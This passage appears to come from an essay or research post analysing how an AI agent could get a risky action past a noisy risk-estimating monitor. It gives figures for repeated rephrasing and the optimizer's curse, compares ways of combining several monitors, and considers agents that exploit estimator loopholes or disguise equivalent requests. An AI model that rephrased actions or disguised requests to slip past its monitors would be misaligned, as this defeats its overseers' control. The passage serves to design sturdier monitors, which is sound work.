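Suppose an action has a true risk of 10^-4 and the limit is 10^-6. Suppose also that the monitor's errors, measured in powers of ten, are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a factor of about three. The action passes only if the estimate is at least 100 times too low, which happens about once in 32,000 attempts. The agent can describe the same action in many ways, and each description gets a new, independent error.

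| Descriptions tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

If an agent picks the plan with the lowest risk estimate from 1,000 equally risky plans, that estimate will typically be about 40 times too low, even if the agent intends no deception. Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Among the problems Bengio and colleagues leave open is an agent that has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

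A margin helps here only if it is very large. To keep the chance of approving an action just over the limit to 1 percent across 100,000 attempts, the monitor could approve only actions whose estimated risk is below about 1/400 of the limit. It would then refuse most actions with a true risk of 10^-7, which is well within the limit.

Using several monitors can make the search harder, depending on how the operator combines their estimates. If one monitor mistakenly reports 10^-12 and two correctly report 10^-4, the geometric mean is about 2 × 10^-7 and the action passes, but it would still fail under the maximum or the arithmetic mean. If all three monitors come from the same base model, though, one trick may make them all underestimate the risk.

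The operator can also remove the benefit of repeated attempts by keeping the highest estimate that any description of an action has received, so that further attempts can only raise the harm bound. To enforce this, the monitor has to recognise when two requests would have the same effect, which an agent could also try to disguise.
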